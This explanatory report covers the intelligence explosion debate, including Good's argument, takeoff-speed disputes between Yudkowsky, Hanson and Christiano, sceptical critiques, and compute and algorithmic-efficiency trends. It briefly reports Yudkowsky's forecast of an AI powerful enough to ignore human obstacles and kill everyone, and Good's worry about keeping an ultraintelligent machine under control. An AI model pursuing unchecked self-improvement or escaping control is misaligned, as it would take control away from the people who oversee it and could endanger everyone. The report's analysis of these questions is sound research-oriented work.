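# Whether an intelligence explosion follows human-level AI, and the role of compute scaling

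## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Each system would help build a better one, which would do the next round of research faster, and advances that now take years would arrive within months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old, but it became a practical question when AI companies began to hand their own research and development (R&D) to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Researchers disagree about whether AI of roughly human ability would be enough to start an explosion. They also disagree about whether more computer chips would drive the acceleration,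 whether the need for them would limit it, and whether it could happen without them.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good named the idea. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that at this point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that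 someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's explosion starts from a machine far above human level, whereas the current debate starts from one at about human level. Good also considered human-level machines. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.

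The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's original argument left implicit the repetition in which a first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on.

But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is better than its designer, but performance levels off about 21 per cent above that of the first machine. Similarly, a company that replaces a thousand researchers with a thousand machines that are exactly as good and as fast has fully automated its research without speeding it up.

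Good took this step for granted when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him and reply that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that better machine designers cannot supply. Whether automation leads to acceleration is therefore an empirical question that depends on measurable quantities.

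### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Such a system could stand in for a competent tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a programmer, so one that could only program would not count.

Full automation of AI research is a narrower achievement. It means that AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company without loss of progress, even if they do other work, such as law, poorly. Chan and colleagues think that AI R&D may well reach this stage before most other work does, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows best. The definition concerns what AI can do, which may differ from how companies use it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs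 that machines could already do at equal cost.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. For example, a model might write half the code for its successor, which then writes two-thirds of the code for the next model. The term doesn't imply any particular speed. Ord uses it broadly, whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or soon taper off.

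Other writers use the term differently, which has caused a good deal of confusion. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, and reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was seeing signs of this. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet." The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions. This report uses Ord's broad sense from here on.

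Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. For example, a laboratory would meet this definition if it kept its staff and stock of chips fixed and the quality of its AI still doubled in twelve months, then in ten, then in eight. Doubling times that shorten only because the laboratory buys more chips every year don't count.

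An intelligence explosion, finally, has two meanings in the recent literature. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are:

- If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is an explosion in both senses.
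- If doublings shorten from 12 months to one month and then stay there, capabilities never reach infinity, but a year now holds twelve years of progress at the old pace. Only Chan and colleagues would call this an explosion.
- If each doubling takes 1 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 12 months, the curve does run to infinity, but only after a century. Ten years in, a doubling would still take almost eleven months, and nobody would notice anything explosive.

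This report uses Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, which is years of progress within months. Reaching infinity is a property of an equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. People could observe years of progress within months, although Chan and colleagues concede that even this is tricky to turn into a precise test. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion that runs on software alone, but it is not sufficient because it can still be very slow, as in the century-long example. "Takeoff" refers to the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast or gradual depending on how long it lasts.

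### Software-only and wider explosions

AI can improve AI through better software or through more and better hardware. Software here covers algorithms, data, code and the way a company organises its research. A software-only intelligence explosion comes from software improvements while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In a wider explosion, AI also improves or adds to the hardware by designing better chips, helping to make them or helping to pay for them.

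The two kinds of feedback run at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Ord's examples span a wider range. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. A successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

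The broadest version of the claim includes the economy. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. The same loop can operate within a single firm, where better models bring in revenue that the firm spends on chips. A software-only explosion does not depend on this loop and could in principle happen in existing data centres.

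### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Compute is short for computing power. AI companies use it for three purposes that matter to the argument, and the effects of a shortage depend on which purpose it limits.

Training compute is used to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, usually on unreleased trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Inference compute is used to run models after training. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's inference capacity at around ten trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word.

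Better algorithms can replace some extra chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as their benchmark. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700, so one chip could do the training that once took 700 chips running for the same length of time. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled between nine and ten times in seven years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company with ten times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

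Efficiency is different from intelligence. Chan and colleagues distinguish the compute needed to train a system from the compute needed to run it. Reducing the first lets a company build a more capable system with the chips it has, while reducing the second lets it run more copies of the same system. Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track only efficiency, and Ord says they really describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

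In economics, elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers speed up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and each extra 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

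### The argument in five premises

With these terms, we can divide Good's single step into five claims. Each could be false even if the earlier ones are true, and compute plays a different role in each.

1. *AI comes to do AI research as well as people.* This includes choosing problems and judging results as well as writing code and running experiments. Training compute matters most here. Developers have made models more capable partly by training them with more compute, so the date at which AI reaches this level depends in part on how fast they add chips.

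2. *This multiplies research effort.* Inference compute sets the number of automated researchers and how fast they work. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Chan and colleagues divide OpenAI's ten trillion daily tokens by that figure and get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

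3. *The extra effort outweighs diminishing returns.* The easiest ideas go first, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. For progress to accelerate, improvements in AI must enlarge the research workforce faster than the remaining problems get harder. Compute complicates the measurement. Software improved in the past while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so some of the progress that looks like a return to research effort may really be a return to chips.

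4. *Neither compute nor any other bottleneck stops it.* Experiment compute is the obvious candidate. A million automated researchers who share enough chips for a thousand experiments may achieve little more than a thousand researchers would. Training compute could also run short, if the best new algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Other possible bottlenecks are data, tasks that resist automation and sheer waiting time, since a major training run can take three months or more.

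5. *The gains are broad, not confined to AI research.* Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. Growth in training compute might carry AI past people at optimising algorithms without doing the same in fields where good data are scarce. Compute enters a second time through money, because AI that is useful in many industries can pay for more chips.

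The outcome depends on which claim is false. If returns diminish too quickly, full automation produces a burst of progress that fades. If there is a bottleneck, research speeds up only to the pace the scarce input allows. If the gains stay narrow, AI companies could see extraordinary progress in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while medicine or management changes much more slowly. The bottleneck claim is harder to meet for a software-only explosion, which has to rely on existing chips. In a wider explosion, AI could help produce more chips, though manufacturing and construction are slower than software research.

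## Fast and gradual takeoff

Some people who expect AI to go far beyond human level think the transition will be fast, taking days or months. Others think it will be gradual, taking years, and that weaker systems will have changed the world before it starts. A fast takeoff would give little warning. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual one would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, although competition among many companies and states would make the outcome hard to control.

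### What "fast" has meant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed three categories of takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different test in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), based on world output (the total value of what the world economy produces). Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

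Christiano's "slow" is still very fast by ordinary standards. At 3 per cent annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19 per cent annual growth, and a one-year doubling could follow immediately. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can substitute perfectly for people and that AI output triples every year. If AI output starts at about one-eightieth of what people produce, it raises world output by roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent in successive years. With a little ordinary growth added, world output doubles over the first four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet AI grows from about 1 per cent of the world economy to three-quarters of it in five years.

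The label "slow takeoff" has annoyed people on both sides. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that readers will take it to mean that advanced AI is further away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano himself wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI will have a larger impact on the world, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a running commentary on the essay followed by a conversation between the two, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, pointed out that the impact comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and may well come later when measured from today.

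### Arguments for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky developed much of his case in arguments with the economist Robin Hanson, through a long exchange of essays that began in late 2008 and an in-person debate in 2011. He gave the fullest statement of his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

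He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for three views of AI:

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose an AI gains only the logarithm of the work it puts in. In base ten, a million units of work yield a gain of 6, and adding that gain to the original work raises the yield only to about 6.000003.
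- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, much as science and investment have done.
- With *k* well above 1 and each round of improvement quick, there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the third view comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although it should have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. A modest change in brain design also gave people an enormous practical advantage over other apes. People then went from farming to computers even though none of their inventions let them enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects its progress to be much steeper than human progress. He calls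 his own summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified".

The reactor's growth rate also depended on how long each cycle took, as well as on *k*. At a *k* of 1.0006, its neutron count doubled every two minutes, because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of by-products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached that *k* alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could complete each cycle of self-improvement quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers.

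Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a formula, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence costs. Imagine a system that scores 100 on some scale and receives 100 units of effort a year. If each extra point costs 10 units, it gains 10 points a year, which is 10 per cent. Now let the AI do all the design work itself, so that a system with twice the intelligence supplies twice the effort. Its growth at 200 points depends on what has happened to recalcitrance:

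| Cost of one more point | Effort per year | Points gained per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves to 5 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Stays at 10 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Doubles to 20 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Quadruples to 40 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

The growth rate rises only if improvement gets easier. In Bostrom's explosive model, recalcitrance, or the difficulty of improvement, falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

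To justify the assumption, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months or so under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research needed to keep chips improving at the usual pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling the number of transistors also did not double intelligence. If it had, machines would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. This criticism does not refute the formula, because the formula is nearly a definition. But it can't be used to make forecasts without a figure for recalcitrance, and the figure Bostrom used is poorly supported.

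### Arguments for a gradual takeoff

Hanson argued that most innovation comes from many small improvements by many people and firms, so one AI project would have little chance of outpacing everybody else combined. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he notes that Hanson had not confirmed, the world economy would account for most AI progress for some time, and no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of it. Hanson still expected rapid growth, with the economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one system could pull ahead of the rest by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought it could, because it would use each gain to improve its own design further.

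Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. By the time the strongest systems arrive, the economy and the armed forces would have been using weaker ones for years.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly less advanced precursor usually comes first, but he argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology often has nowhere near 10 per cent of the impact. Chimpanzees, he notes, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all its ideas and did a tenth of its business.

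Christiano had already responded to the argument that the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans suggests a fast takeoff. Evolution was not selecting for usefulness, he argued, so there was no pressure to produce apes only slightly worse than humans at engineering. AI developers do select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find the valuable intermediate systems that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky answers that the human case is still evidence that a small addition to a design can open up many fields at once. Both points seem right, so the comparison shows that a sudden widening of ability is possible, but not that it is likely under a process that rewards every useful step.

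They also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks this misses how feedback works, because a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001 are almost the same but lead to very different results. Over ten thousand rounds, the first divides the starting quantity by about 22,000 and the second multiplies it by about as much. But the prompt neutrons in Chicago went through ten thousand rounds in about a second. If each round needed a three-month training run, ten thousand rounds would take more than two thousand years. At a *k* of 1.001, even doubling takes almost 700 rounds. Passing *k* = 1 would therefore look sudden only if the rounds were very short or if *k* soon rose well above 1.

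### Chalmers's premises and two sceptics

Chalmers divides the argument into premises so that a critic can say which one is false. The premises are that human-level AI will exist, that if it does, AI more intelligent than any person will follow, and that if that exists, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse will follow. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. The last step also needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks that designers 10 per cent more capable would probably achieve gains of well over 10 per cent. His example is Alan Turing, who differed from an average person by a relatively small amount but could design a computer, when the average person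 could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and is weak evidence about a long run of improvements. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries could not have done his work. Chalmers replies to the second point that the argument does not need general intelligence and would work with any capacity that helps to produce more of itself. Skill at AI research would qualify. Thorstad answered that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. This is no longer true of AI in general, which weakens his second objection but not his first.

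Thorstad argues that growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude is so unusual that claims of it need very strong evidence. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead. He also points to diminishing returns. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms also limit growth. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

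The last argument is weaker than it looks, at least for the games. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. So a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds, and it isn't obvious whether the rating or the odds should count as the measure of intelligence.

A more general reply is that Thorstad argues only against growth that continues until machines exceed people by several orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge, and making years of progress within months might require no more than that. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, so refuting the most extreme growth curve does not rule out the others. Thorstad's arguments make a long explosion doubtful, but they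 apply much less to a short one.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, raised a different objection in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it without limit. For example, a clever person ten thousand years ago had few words, no books and little to work on. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. On this view, the intelligence that builds AI belongs to civilisation as a whole, which has long improved itself at a roughly linear pace because every gain runs into a new bottleneck.

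Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He argues that differences among people set no upper limit on intelligence, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't show whether humans can reach the Moon. He also argues that a collective doesn't always beat an individual, since Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of opponents who coordinated online. He points as well to the program AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing and surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly, but he blames human bureaucracy.

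His best reply concerns researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to run experiments on computers. He guesses that progress might then speed up only fifty-fold, which would still be an enormous change. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because dependence on an environment implies some limit without showing how tight it is. Go is a favourable case, because the rules are the whole environment and a computer can simulate them perfectly. AI research is closer to Go in this respect than medicine is, although AI experiments use a lot of computing power. The Decoder reports that Chollet has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science. This is consistent with his essay, in which he denied only that self-improvement would be explosive.

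### Jumps and speed

Whether progress jumps and whether it is fast are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive in one advance. In 2007, for example, computer chess ratings rose by slightly more than five years' worth at once, but this did not start an explosion. An intelligence explosion could happen without any jump, with each step only a little faster than the one before. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) similarly separates the "sudden emergence" of human-level AI from an "explosive aftermath".

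The two questions also rest on different evidence. Jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. This is a reason to doubt that human-level AI will appear suddenly, but not a reason to expect slow progress afterwards. On speed, the group argues separately that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. It found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it allowed that a good quantitative model could change its mind.

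Christiano's test combines the questions of whether progress is continuous and how fast it is. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he expects AI that produces economic growth of 50 per cent to come before AI that produces 100 per cent, probably by years. If the gap were three weeks, progress would still be continuous but would fail his test. The test also measures effects on the economy, which may lag far behind what AI can do. The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact. For example, AI could improve enormously inside a few data centres while regulators were still deciding whether to allow the previous year's version to drive lorries.

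### What has happened since 2018

Events since Christiano's essay have supported him on one important point, that weaker but useful systems would come first. AI took over most of the coding at AI companies before any of them had fully automated its research, and several developers have built systems of similar ability. A common picture of fast takeoff, in which a lone project achieves a breakthrough in an otherwise unchanged world, now looks much less likely.

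Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same period. In 2021 he thought that many abilities had seemed to appear at once between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had shocked its field. He also said that regulation and slow adoption would keep useful precursors from showing up in world output. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles killed everyone. AI has so far not pushed world output anywhere near a four-year doubling, which is consistent with his forecast.

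Christiano's test therefore has no result yet. If the first one-year doubling of output began in 2031, a four-year doubling would have to start by 2027 for takeoff to count as slow. If AI reached human level within a few years, growth stayed ordinary until then, and output soon afterwards doubled in a single year, takeoff would count as fast even if AI itself had improved smoothly throughout.

No one has yet observed full automation of AI research, on which both camps' arguments about feedback depend. Researchers close to the work remain divided about it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Sixteen interviews included technical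 doubts about explosive growth, but only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The sample was not random, and most of the 182 people approached did not take part.

A newer version of the gradual view is that the self-improvement loop exists but is probably weak. The 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to their own development and bring destabilising social change within a few years. It also predicts that friction at each stage will cancel much of the gain, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

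## How growing compute drives AI progress

AI improved quickly for more than a decade before it could do much research itself, largely because developers trained each generation of models with more compute than the last. Growth in compute still drives much of the ordinary progress that an intelligence explosion would have to outpace.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every sentence perfectly. A scaling law is a formula that relates the rest of the loss to training compute:

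loss = irreducible loss + *a* × compute^(−*b*)

Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from many training runs. Under this formula, ten times more compute always removes the same percentage of the reducible loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the irreducible loss at 1.9 in their experiments with small models. If a model starts with a loss of 2.9 and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above 1.9, its loss falls to 2.70, then 2.54, then 2.41. Adding the same amount of compute each year lowers the loss by less and less, so a developer has to multiply compute by the same factor each year to keep progress steady.

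The formula also assumes that the developer uses the compute well. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text it learns from, so a developer with more compute can increase either one. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into the model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team was wrong partly because it used small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute developers need by less than a factor of ten over much of the range they use today.

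Loss measures a model's usefulness only indirectly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures it more directly with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same algorithms at every size. Over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times longer. This is decent evidence that multiplying compute by a given factor raises ability by a constant proportion, but it comes from only two families, the gains shrank somewhat at the top of the range, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

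### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. They made two further uses of compute important.

One use of growing compute is large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the model produces its own attempts, this stage can use a lot of compute without more text from the internet.

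Models can also use more compute at run time, known as inference compute, to reason for longer. Before answering, a model writes out its working, tries different approaches and looks for mistakes. There is some evidence from games that inference compute can replace training compute. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites a 2021 result for the board game Hex. About 16 times more compute at run time improved a Hex program as much as 10 times more compute in training. But the developer has to pay for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model, while training is paid for once.

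Progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, according to the research group's *Trends in AI*. Not all of this came from larger training runs. In a 2026 survey of software progress for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

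### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Spending on training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar has recently risen by 49 per cent a year. Together, these multiply compute by about 5.2 a year. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Companies now disclose little about their training runs, so the trend is less certain after early 2025.

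The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that the stock had tripled during the year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar growth rate, 3.3 times a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will eventually fall to 2.5 times a year as well.

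Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more:

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho (2026) | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The last range is an 80 per cent interval, and the others are 95 per cent intervals or similar. The central estimates run from about 3 to 10 times a year, and each is very uncertain. The 700-fold gain since 2019 in matching GPT-2's text prediction averages only about 2.5 times a year, but it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining.

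Estimates of efficiency growth vary partly because data is scarce. A common method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls, but few models have both a known compute budget and comparable scores. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar problem when compute is held fixed instead, with yearly gains on its capability scale ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether a software-only explosion would happen.

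### Combining compute and efficiency

If a developer uses 4 times as much training compute each year and its algorithms become 3 times more efficient, its effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12-fold, or about 1.08 orders of magnitude. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reaches a similar figure. It multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chip performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result down to 10.

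Now suppose that training compute stops growing but efficiency still triples every year. Each year adds only 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the 12-fold gain takes about 2.3 years. The faster efficiency grows, the less a freeze matters:

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth with 4× more compute | Years for the same gain with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12× | 2.3 |
| 6× | 24× | 1.8 |
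| 10× | 40× | 1.6 |

These estimates of the delay are probably too low, because they assume efficiency would improve just as quickly without new chips. Researchers need compute for experiments, and some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs.

### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

In 2024 Aschenbrenner used this kind of arithmetic, which he called "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude), to forecast human-level AI. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschool child, GPT-3 (2020) to a primary school pupil, and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright secondary school student. He estimated that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

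He then projected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", which meant letting models reason at length, use computers and work independently on long projects. He compared the previous jump to the difference between a preschooler and a secondary school student, and argued that another such jump could produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher. He called this outcome "strikingly plausible" by 2027, but warned that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of data.

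The forecast depends on the growth continuing. Aschenbrenner put the trends at about half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and efficiency, or 4 orders of magnitude in four years combined. His best guess of 5 therefore needed growth above the trend. So far the compute trend has roughly held. Grok 4, released a little over two years after GPT-4, used between 12 and 60 times as much training compute, depending on which estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is an increase of 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, which matches his trend or somewhat exceeds it. Efficiency gains of 3 times a year or more would also fit his trend. He was also right about unhobbling, since models now reason at length and work as agents.

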